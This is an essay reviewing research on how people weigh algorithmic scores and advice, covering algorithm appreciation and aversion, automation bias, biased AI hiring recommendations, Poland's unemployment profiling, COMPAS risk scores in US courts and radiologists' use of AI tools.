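In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people treat advice differently when they think an algorithm produced it. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man from a photograph. His actual weight was 164 pounds. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Some read that the number came from other people, and the rest read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

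The table shows the average weight that participants gave the advice in this experiment and three similar ones.

| Estimate | Participants | Advice from people | Advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next chart position of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

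With these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved nine pounds towards the algorithm's advice but only six towards other people's. In the dating experiment, human advice got about 0.11 less weight than the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues described that experiment to 119 academic experts on decision-making, who predicted on average that human advice would get 0.14 more.

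People also preferred the algorithm when they could compare the two advisers directly. Of 52 participants given the choice, 39 chose to see its advice.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still fall further short of the weight they should give it. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm had drawn on estimates from 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when the best weight was almost 1.

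Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 American national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their work. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. The researchers conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they ignored the algorithm. The evidence for this is rather weak because it rests on three events. For one of them, the advice was that there was a 12% chance of a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. The researchers scored forecasters on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who adopted the advice on all three events would have averaged about 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering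 50% every time.

### Avoidance after seeing an algorithm err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 participants played MBA admissions officers and forecast how real students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores, work experience and essay quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

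The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. For 15 students, one group saw the model's forecasts, a second made its own, and a third did both. These groups learned each student's true result immediately. The fourth group skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the student's true result earned a dollar.

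The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues got the same result in three further studies. In two of them, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and made almost twice as much error as the model. In the other, they chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain the result.

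Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison.

It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a forecaster after seeing its mistakes. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was much closer but still too many. After making some forecasts, people also halved their expectations of themselves, from about 17 exact answers to eight, when the truth was about two. Although they lowered their expectations of both, only their general confidence in the model fell significantly. Choosing their own forecasts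 over the model's more accurate ones was the mistake that cost them money.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with a human on particular skills. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, and that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this might forgive a person's error because they expect the person to improve, but take a model's error as a sign of a permanent fault.

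### How far the two results fit together

The main difference between Logg's and Dietvorst's experiments is that Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. According to Logg and colleagues, even Dietvorst's participants preferred the model or were indifferent if they hadn't seen it perform.

Logg and colleagues tested this with the airline task, without giving any feedback. When 206 people chose between the model and another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model. When 197 others chose between the model and their own estimate, 66% chose the model. People therefore trusted themselves more than a stranger, but most still initially preferred the algorithm.

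The two teams also measured different things. A person who wants to give the model a weight of 0.45 can do so in Logg's design, but in Dietvorst's she has to choose between 0 and 1, and 0 is closer. The same attitude could therefore look like appreciation in Logg's results and aversion in Dietvorst's.

Later experiments identify conditions that reduce the aversion. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that it disappears as the error people see from the AI gets smaller, or the human's error gets larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The type of task also matters. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitated to use them for tasks that seemed subjective. These findings need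 not conflict with Logg's results on songs and dating, because her participants were predicting other people's tastes, and those predictions could be right or wrong.

If these results carry over to the employment office, caseworkers might trust a new score before they have any evidence about it, then abandon it after a few memorable errors, even if their own forecasts are worse. An organisation that introduces a score could see both reactions within a year and learn little from them about how good the score is.

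### Automation bias

A caseworker might also keep following a score when information in front of her shows that it is wrong. This is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, she follows wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews both automation bias and complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system closely.

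Both errors could occur in the invented employment office. Suppose a man in the high band has just lost his home and can't keep appointments. His band entitles him only to job listings, and his caseworker makes an omission error by not looking further. Suppose also that a woman in the low band tells her caseworker that her former employer will rehire her next month. He writes this down but books her on the long course anyway, which is a commission error.

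Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors largely by attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Suppose a caseworker handles 40 cases a day and needs five minutes to check each band, or 200 minutes in total. If checking changes the offer in only two cases, she spends 190 minutes on checks that change nothing. A busy person will naturally start to use that time for other work. Whether this is sensible depends on how much harm the two errors do, and she can't tell in advance which cases they will be in.

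The review concludes that both experts and beginners show complacency and automation bias. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. Reminding office staff to think for themselves is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Relying heavily on advice isn't enough to show automation bias, because the advice may deserve it. Researchers have to look at cases where the advice is wrong and people could have noticed. People also need time with a system before they can become complacent. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues therefore let people get used to a decision aid that worked correctly, then studied how they responded when it first failed, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none.

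### Advice that fits what people already believe

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people show automation bias in public-sector decisions by deferring to machines in particular. In their first experiment, participants saw a forecast of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the forecast came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm's forecast more often than the expert's.

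The result suggests that calling a forecast algorithmic doesn't make people more deferential, but it doesn't show that they resist wrong advice. If participants had followed half of the misleading forecasts from each source, the experiment would have shown no difference, even though they would have been relying far too much on bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of omission and commission errors doesn't depend on a comparison with a human adviser, so this result doesn't contradict it.

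The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a forecast of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits what one already believes. The effect was no stronger when the advice came from the algorithm than when it came from the human expert.

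Participants in these two experiments were ordinary citizens, in a setting where citizens can make such decisions. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants again showed no automation bias, but they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more aware of discrimination because of the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently revealed that Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in other ways, such as their training. To separate the explanations, researchers could repeat the experiment with civil servants in a country that has had no such scandal.

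In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuitive professional judgement. The study concludes that officers may be able to correct a faulty system, but may also hold on to their biases when a fair system contradicts them.

Giving more credence to advice one agrees with can be perfectly rational. Suppose an officer is choosing between two districts and is 70% sure that the next burglary will be in the north, and the system picks the right district 70% of the time. If the system also says north, and its errors are independent of the officer's, the chance becomes

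(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84.

If the system says south, its advice cancels out the officer's 70% confidence in north and leaves him at 50%. He should therefore act more confidently on advice that agrees with him, provided that his 70% rests on evidence. If it rests on a prejudice and he has no reason to favour either district, he should be only 70% sure after the system says north, but he will feel 84% sure. Advice can strengthen a prejudice even if it is right as often as its designers claim.

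### Whether people and AI do better together

Many organisations keep a person in charge because they expect the person and the system to catch each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this expectation by combining more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was fairly small but unlikely to be due to chance (−0.23 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

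Requiring a person and a model together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. If a caseworker is right in 70% of cases, a model in 80% and the pair in 77%, the model has helped the caseworker, but the result still counts as a loss because the model alone would have been right more often.

The average also combines two opposite results. The combination improved on people working alone when they were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. To see how this could happen, suppose a model makes yes-or-no forecasts for 100 people and gets 80 right, and a caseworker reverses 20 of them. If she picks those 20 at random, about 16 were right, and the total falls from 80 to 68. She improves on the model only if more than half of the forecasts she reverses were wrong, although only a fifth of all the forecasts were. If the model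 had been right only 60 times, she would have 40 mistakes to find instead of 20, and she might know enough to find them.

These experiments used systems available before mid-2024. Newer systems outperform many of those, so how well people perform compared with AI will have changed on many tasks. Reversing a model's forecasts still improves accuracy only if people reverse more wrong forecasts than right ones. This gets harder as the model improves, because a caseworker using a model that is right 95 times in 100 has only five mistakes to find.

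### Biased recommendations in hiring

Employers can also ask a language model to recommend candidates from their CVs. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how recommendations that favour a racial group affect people's choices. Its 528 participants screened CVs alongside simulated AI models, and the researchers controlled how biased the models were.

In the hiring experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants with no AI help or a neutral AI chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured whichever group it did. With a severely biased one, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, so their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

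Selective adherence can't easily explain this, because participants showed no overall preference for either group when they chose alone, and they followed recommendations biased in either direction. They seem to have taken on a preference from the recommendations rather than used them to justify one they already had. Wilson and colleagues also found that, under some circumstances, the bias could influence people's decisions even if they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

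Each of these choices may have looked reasonable, because a recommendation is a fair way to break the tie when two applicants seem about equally good, and a single pair of CVs doesn't show that the adviser is biased. Suppose a recruiter faces 100 such pairs, each with one white and one non-white applicant, and the AI always recommends the white one. If she follows it 90 times, she will choose 90 white applicants and ten non-white applicants, without ever preferring a worse candidate. She could notice the pattern only by looking at many decisions together, which recruiters who fill one post at a time rarely do.

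Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* reports that people couldn't adequately identify and correct the AI system's bias. This is a problem for human review, a common safeguard. HCAMag cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it. If reviewers follow a biased system nine times out of ten, their review removes little of the bias.

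The simulation let Wilson and colleagues control the bias, which they couldn't have done with a commercial product. The 90% therefore isn't an estimate of how biased hiring is at companies that use language models, since that depends on how biased their models are. A real language model can also write a fluent paragraph about why one applicant suits the job better. Logg's participants saw only a number from a source they knew almost nothing about, so her results don't show how much weight people would give to a number that comes with an argument.

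### From the laboratory to the office

Logg's design requires a first estimate, and many caseworkers never make one. If the band is on the screen before the jobseeker sits down, the caseworker has no independent opinion to compare with her final one. Asking her to write down an opinion first would make the measurement possible, but it might change her behaviour, because people may be reluctant to abandon a number they have just committed to. Researchers also can't calculate a weight from a band such as "low". They can instead count how often people who first disagreed with the band change their minds, but this misses anyone who became less sure without switching.

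Feedback also differs at work. Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer seconds after each forecast and could compare it with the model's forecast. At the employment office, results take six months and rarely show whether a score was wrong, so caseworkers may never see a clear error like those that put Dietvorst's participants off the model. They may instead hear about one spectacular failure from a colleague, whereas participants in these experiments had no colleagues to discuss the algorithm with. Colleagues could warn each other about a bad score or persuade each other that everyone follows it.

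A participant who trusted the wrong forecaster lost a few dollars at most, whereas a caseworker may have to explain her decision to an angry jobseeker, a manager or an appeal panel. Having to answer for the result could make her check the score more carefully, or it could make her follow the score because she expects less blame for a mistake if she did.

Experiments with a single easy task probably underestimate how often busy staff miss a score's mistakes, because complacency appears when tasks compete for attention. Participants who guess a man's weight from a photograph have nothing else to do at that moment, while a caseworker has other people waiting. Participants also see a few dozen forecasts at most, which probably adds to the underestimate because they have little time to get into the habit of accepting them.

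## What officials and professionals do with scores at work

Between 2014 and 2019 every public employment office in Poland had to score its unemployed clients, and the software logged each case in which a counsellor changed the result. According to early government figures, counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Judges in the American courts that the sociologist Angèle Christin studied said they ignored the risk scores in defendants' files, and nobody mentioned the scores in hearings. The low rate of changes in Poland is not clear evidence of automation bias, because many offices disliked the score and their counsellors could shape it before it appeared on the screen. The judges' accounts are not clear evidence of algorithm aversion either, since a number can influence a judge who never mentions it.

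### How Poland scored its unemployed

In 2011, Polish employment offices gave training, subsidised work or similar help to fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people. The law gave priority to certain groups, but these covered about 90% of the unemployed, so counsellors could choose almost anyone. The labour ministry had no direct authority over the offices, which local governments ran, but it could propose laws and develop software. It used both to make the offices sort people by score.

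Two Warsaw sociologists, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that policymakers called the score "objective" and counsellors' assessments "subjective". The ministry promised common standards across the country. Critics of the old system had complained that counsellors gave the best help to the people easiest to place in jobs.

The score came from a simple points table, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstruct in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* from the questionnaire and its scoring key. Civil servants wrote most of the 24 questions, and a statistician later revised them slightly. The software took eight answers from a client's registration, such as her age, education and time out of work. A counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points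 meant lower presumed employability. The table gave every woman one point, so no woman could score 0. The total put each client in one of three groups.

| Group | Points | What the office could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 to 22 | mainly help with finding vacancies; training or a business grant if the office thought it justified |
| Middle | 23 to 59 | the widest range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and business grants |
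| Bottom | 60 to 155 | outside contractors and two kinds of optional programme, where these existed |

Few offices ran the optional programmes or hired contractors, so people in the bottom group got hardly any help. They made up about a third of the unemployed, perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Their one advantage was free health insurance without having to look for work. Everyone else had to look for work and take part in programmes to keep their insurance.

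Several questions were about what people wanted from the state. A woman who had registered mainly for health insurance got 4 points, and another 4 if she wouldn't have registered had she had other insurance. If she thought that she had no chance of finding work and that the office should find her a job, she got 7. A woman with 50 points from the other questions could apply for a course if she gave the approved answer to all three, but the answers just described would bring her to 65 and make her ineligible. Such answers may be informative about a person's prospects, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that they also express the designers' ideas of how a good unemployed person should think.

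### Why counsellors rarely changed the result

A counsellor who disagreed with the computed group could move the client to another one. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of results, but about half of them (49.3%) had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because caseloads were large, with an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, the average counsellor changed one or two results, and those who changed any changed about three.

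Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate of changes partly to paperwork. Counsellors had to type a justification each time they changed the computed group, and the ministry could check it, whereas accepting the group required no explanation. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes.

Counsellors had little time for extra writing. In one office they saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviews. Across the country, the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If a justification took five minutes to write, each override took a counsellor about as much time as interviewing another client.

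Most of the evidence suggests that the low override rate did not mean counsellors thought the results were right. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that 44% of job centres called profiling useless and 80% wanted it changed in the government's own evaluation. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that counsellors were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it.

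This kind of deference differs from the lapses of attention that psychologists call automation bias. More time or a better display might help a counsellor who doesn't notice that a result is wrong. Making her more alert won't change the decision if she already notices the error but accepts the result because an override means extra work and may attract the ministry's attention.

The ministry's training material told counsellors that they could override the result when they sensed that a client's attitude did not match his answers. Here at least, the override served to catch people who gave false answers, not to correct a faulty points table.

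Overrides this rare can't have corrected many mistakes. If the table put 10% of people in the wrong group, counsellors would have openly corrected fewer than 6% of those errors, even if every override was right.

### Choosing the answers

Counsellors had much more influence over the answers. The ministry advised them not to show clients the questionnaire or the list of possible answers, because it feared people would lie to get better services. The questions therefore sounded open-ended to clients, and counsellors had to fit the replies to a fixed list.

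One question asked what the client was able or ready to do to improve her chances of finding work. The listed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working shifts, going abroad and taking a job without a contract. A client who couldn't see the list might not think of many of these. She might also say that she would go abroad if the pay was good enough. The form couldn't record that condition, so the counsellor had to decide whether she was willing. An experienced counsellor told the researchers that this question needed so much explaining that she had to steer the conversation.

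Another question asked what made it difficult for the client to take up work. It had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record weren't among them, although clients repeatedly mentioned both. One counsellor recorded a homeless client's difficulty as "too much competition" if the client only lacked an address, and as poor job-search and self-presentation skills if he was dirty. Another looked for a listed problem that went with homelessness, such as bad health. Counsellors also said they made sure that a homeless client ended up in the bottom group regardless of his points.

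Some counsellors probably didn't ask every question. They might assume that a client who had turned down several job offers lacked motivation, although he may have had good reasons or his situation may have changed since. Other counsellors adjusted the result to what the client expected, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

Two counsellors could therefore enter different answers for the same person. The ministry had standardised how the answers were turned into a group, but it left much of the judgement about what to enter to the counsellors. In Luhmann's terms, the entries were tightly coupled to the group but only loosely coupled to the client, though applying his terms here is an inference.

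It had also made that judgement harder to see. An override left a record of the counsellor's reasons, but a generous or harsh reading of an answer looked like something the client had said. A ministry analyst studying the database would find a homeless man listed as facing too much competition, and could not tell that the form had needed another answer. This is uncertainty absorption, and it happens before the software has calculated anything.

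Clients didn't see which answers the counsellor ticked, and they couldn't appeal against the result. One client learned only from the researcher that there were three groups, and didn't know which one they had been put in.

These hidden decisions could help or harm a client. A counsellor who counts a hesitant reply as a yes may keep someone eligible for training. Putting a homeless man in the bottom group spares him a compulsory job search and secures his health insurance, but makes him ineligible for a course he might have wanted. Nobody has published the later employment records that would show which choices turned out well.

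### Choosing among those who qualified

Clients in the middle group could apply for a course, but there wasn't enough money for all of them, so counsellors had to choose again. Under the reform, offices with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Counsellors therefore kept favouring people who would probably find work anyway, from among those the score had made eligible.

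The score therefore influenced refusals more than offers. A client with 65 points was practically excluded from the regular programmes unless the counsellor changed the result, but for a client with 40 points almost everything still depended on the counsellor. Calling the whole system "advisory" or "automated" would be misleading, because the score's influence depended on how many points a client had.

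Pressure from outside the offices ended the system, although the override rate had shown hardly any sign of trouble. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until the Panoptykon Foundation, a campaign group, took it to court and won. The Constitutional Tribunal then ruled, on procedural grounds, that the profiling violated data protection standards. Poland's Supreme Audit Office called the exclusion of the bottom group discriminatory, and the government withdrew the system in 2019.

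### Risk scores in American courts

American judges get their scores from someone else, and they have far more freedom to ignore them. The best-known scoring tool is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed in 1998 to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. *Why Organization Matters in "Algorithmic Discrimination"* (Schwarting and Ulbricht, 2022) uses COMPAS to study how courts, as organisations, handle scores. It reinterprets other researchers' findings using Luhmann's theory and includes no new fieldwork.

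COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using about 137 variables. These include the defendant's criminal record, age, job and family circumstances. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as moderate, and 8 to 10 as high. The judge receives a report with the score, and the defence lawyer usually sees it too, but the company that makes COMPAS keeps secret the details of how it calculates the score.

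Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016 that judges may consider the score in sentencing but don't have to. No rule sets out what a judge must do with a score of 8. An override rate like the Polish one can't be calculated, because the score isn't tied to a particular sentence that a judge could depart from.

Schwarting and Ulbricht describe the difference with two of Luhmann's concepts. A conditional programme is an if-then rule, and the person who applies it isn't held responsible for the outcome. A purposive programme sets a goal and leaves the choice of means to the decision-maker, who has to answer for that choice. COMPAS follows if-then rules when it turns answers into a number. The judge uses that number purposively, because she is looking for a rightful verdict and the score is only one piece of information that might help. The two sociologists don't apply these concepts to Poland,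 but by the same logic the cut-off at 60 points was a conditional programme that allowed exceptions, though these were rarely made.

Christin's fieldwork, which Schwarting and Ulbricht rely on heavily, combined observation, interviews and documents. Judges told her that they ignored the scores and trusted their own training and experience. Pretrial and probation officers still put a score in the files. The score sheet was usually near the end of a thick file and lacked the handwritten remarks found on other pages. No judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer mentioned the score in the hearings.

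Schwarting and Ulbricht give several reasons why judges might have little use for the score. Much of the information behind it is already in the file, so a judge who has read the file learns little from the score. She can also question the defendant in the hearing and compare his story with those of the victim and witnesses. She has to justify her decision in terms of the law, and a score isn't a legal argument. The constitution protects her independence, and judges have long resisted being measured.

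Some court staff are less dismissive. Schwarting and Ulbricht also cite Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), who found that court staff considered COMPAS useful but routinely treated it as one element among many. Staff interpreted the score using what else they knew about a defendant, and a score they accepted as legitimate could in turn influence how they saw that other information.

The probation officers behaved more like the Polish counsellors. Christin found that they adjusted the data they entered until they got the score they thought was right for the defendant. This may be because they have to produce a score and can express disagreement only through the data they enter, whereas a judge who distrusts a score can leave the sheet unread. If so, some of the scores judges receive partly reflect an officer's opinion, with no indication of which ones.

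Courts pay for scores that judges say they don't use. Schwarting and Ulbricht cite a classic argument by the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March (1981) that organisations gather far more information than they need for their decisions, partly because having it looks responsible and can help justify a decision afterwards. Court managers also wanted to spend money more efficiently, send fewer people to prison and move low-risk offenders into social programmes. Adding a sheet to each file satisfied the managers without forcing the judges to change how they reasoned.

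### Whether an unmentioned score has an effect

Schwarting and Ulbricht conclude that courts often minimise or ignore the COMPAS score, and they use this to challenge the common assumption that people rely too much on software. The observations show that scores play little part in what courts say in public, but they are weaker evidence about how much scores affect what judges decide.

Schwarting and Ulbricht themselves point out that the reasons a judge gives present her decision in an acceptable form and aren't a record of how she reached it. Her silence about a score therefore doesn't show that she ignored it. She might notice a score of 9 at the back of the file, impose a longer sentence, and explain it entirely by the seriousness of the crime. She also has a motive to tell an interviewer that she relies on her own expertise, because judges' standing depends largely on their independence.

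A better test would compare the sentences of defendants who score 4 and 5. Their scores differ by one point, but the report labels the first group low risk and the second moderate. If judges ignore COMPAS, the label shouldn't affect the sentences. But probation officers who trust a defendant may adjust his answers to lower his score from 5 to 4, and a judge may then be lenient because she sees the same good qualities in the hearing. Researchers would first have to check whether suspiciously many defendants score exactly 4. The Polish cutoff between 59 and 60 points raises the same problem, since counsellors could move a client across it by changing one answer.

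### Judging whether people were right to depart from a score

People don't choose at random which scores to override, so it is hard to tell whether they choose well. Suppose Polish counsellors moved six clients out of the bottom group and four of them found work, compared with only 30 of every 100 clients who stayed. This difference wouldn't show that the counsellors chose well, because they may have picked people who already had a job in prospect and would have found work in any group. Or the four may have found work because leaving the bottom group gave them access to training, which might have helped many of the remaining clients find work too.

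Outcomes can also mislead when officials follow the scores. If someone in the bottom group was still unemployed a year later, the score seemed correct, even though he had received almost no help. The same problem arises when judges detain defendants because of their scores.

Judges have decent reasons to give COMPAS little weight. Schwarting and Ulbricht cite a test by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was right in about 65% of cases, while a model using only age and criminal history was right in 67%. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as COMPAS. ProPublica's analysis found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not reoffend.

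But a judge who sets the score aside has to rely on something else, which may be worse. Schwarting and Ulbricht themselves mention experimental evidence that people predict reoffending less accurately as they receive more information. They also note that when people meet face to face, age, race and gender easily influence how they judge each other. A judge may notice a lie at a hearing, but she may also distrust someone there because of how he looks or speaks. The observations in Poland and America don't measure how often professionals' own judgement would have been better than the score.

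### What explains the difference

The two settings differ in several ways that could each affect how people use a score.

| | Polish counsellors | American judges |
|---|---|---|
| What the score settles | which programmes a client may apply for | nothing by itself |
| How to set it aside | change it in the software and write a justification | no formal step |
| Other information | an interview of about five minutes | the case file and a hearing |
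| Professional standing | weak | strong, with legal protection |
| Reported behaviour | few overrides, much discretion in the answers | score ignored, or read as one document among many |

Most of these differences push in the same direction, so we can't tell from the comparison which matters most. Judges might start following scores if they had five minutes per defendant, or counsellors might override far more often if nobody asked them for reasons. A government could test the second possibility by dropping the written justification in a random half of its offices. If overrides there rose from six in a thousand to sixty, the paperwork would explain most of the earlier obedience. If they hardly changed, it would become more likely that counsellors follow the scores because they lack time or information, or because they already get the results they want through the answers they enter.

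Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, criticises earlier research on human oversight for concentrating on the limits of people's thinking and neglecting their working conditions. She groups the influences on Polish counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. These overlap in the case of the green warning. It was a software feature, but it discouraged counsellors from making changes because the ministry could check those changes, and perhaps also because counsellors had no strong profession to back them up.

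The title of *Professionals without a Profession?* (2025), a conference paper on employment services, describes caseworkers as doing professional work without an established profession behind them. They have less protection than judges when they disagree with a computer. They may also lack shared standards for disagreeing well, and the paper warns that their decisions could become almost unpredictable and depend heavily on the individual. Giving caseworkers a judge's freedom without a judge's training might therefore increase the number of overrides without improving them.

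Figures that measure staff can also affect how they use figures about their clients, even if they have no opinion on whether the clients' figures are accurate. Polish offices could earn bonuses by helping people who were easy to place. Christin found that legal professionals in the American courts sometimes passed difficult files to other courts or lawyers to improve their own imprisonment statistics.

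Sometimes people set a score aside because they have something more urgent to do. Büchner, Dosdall and Constantiou make a related argument in a chapter of *Algorithmic Regimes*, edited by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues. They compare German police forces, which use software to predict where burglaries are likely, with hospitals, where algorithms support tasks such as accounting and diagnosis. They argue that researchers should ask which of an organisation's goals a system serves, which department uses it, and what other tasks compete with it for staff and money.

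A police commander with four patrol cars might get a burglary warning from prediction software for one district on the night of a big football match. She may believe the warning and still keep all four cars at the stadium. In a count of how often the police act on the software's predictions, her decision would look the same as that of a colleague who ignored the warning because he thought the software was worthless.

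## How a score can create new uncertainty in an organisation

The police commander with four patrol cars had no burglary warnings to weigh before her force bought prediction software. Now she must decide whether to believe one, and if burglars strike while her cars are at the stadium, somebody may ask why she ignored the warning. She may know more about burglaries, but she is less sure what to do and whether she will be blamed.

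Similarly, the employment office uses its bands to decide who gets the long course, but its staff now have to work out what the bands measure, whether to follow them, who is responsible for a mistake, when the model has gone out of date and how jobseekers will adapt to it.

### When a score contradicts a professional

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital responded when AI tools disagreed with them. The researchers spent ten months there from January 2019 and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments. One department looked for lung cancer, one looked for breast cancer, and one estimated children's bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Radiologists made their own judgment before looking at the AI tool's result.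 The cancer tools marked suspicious places on the image and the bone-age tool gave an age, but none gave a reason. In all three departments, the result usually differed from the radiologist's own, and the radiologist became less certain.

Only the lung radiologists ended up with less doubt overall. A lung scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are normal tissue, and the radiologists worried about missing a dangerous one among them. When the tool marked a place they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. For one doctor, the tool marked three places he hadn't expected, and he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. These checks took extra time but made the radiologists more confident, even when they overruled the tool.

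The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their tool marked many places they had already judged harmless, so they glanced at the marks and dismissed them. If the tool didn't mark something that worried them, they didn't treat the missing mark as a reason to skip a biopsy.

The bone age tool is the clearest example of a score creating uncertainty, because estimating bone age had been fairly easy, with little uncertainty, before it arrived. Radiologists had compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, which was more precise than their method allowed. They couldn't tell which bones it relied on, and one doctor wondered whether she was the one who didn't know how to read bone ages. They could only look at the same X-ray again, so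 they rarely changed their estimates.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on how far the tool could reduce the radiologists' doubts, how much time they had, and how much else they could examine. Three departments are too few to separate the effects of these factors. The study also lacked full records of patients' later outcomes, so we don't know whether the lung radiologists' extra confidence was justified.

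Some of the new doubt was reasonable. Suppose a radiologist and a tool each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 81 cases and both wrong in one. They will disagree in the other 18, and each will be right in nine of those. If the radiologist always keeps her own opinion, she gets 90 cases right, as she did without the tool. If a closer look lets her settle 15 of the 18 disagreements correctly, she gets 96 right. The whole improvement comes from the closer look, but at ten minutes a case it takes three hours, which a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day doesn't have.

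A tool that gave reasons might shorten this work. *Critical Engagement*, a 2025 article, argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reaches its recommendation so they can decide whether to change their own judgement. The method behind the bone-age tool could have mapped the areas that mattered most on each X-ray, but the hospital's version didn't include such a map.

Another solution is to stop asking for two opinions on the same case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar want AI systems and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar describes the present situation as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles would prevent many disagreements, but a hospital would have to decide which cases to give to AI and which to radiologists, and it would have fewer chances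 to catch mistakes by comparing two answers.

### Correct answers that are themselves in doubt

A radiologist who can't see a tool's reasons might still ask how often it is right. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at the same hospital, most of them also radiologists, who tried to find out. They chose five tools with impressive published results and tested them on the hospital's own cases.

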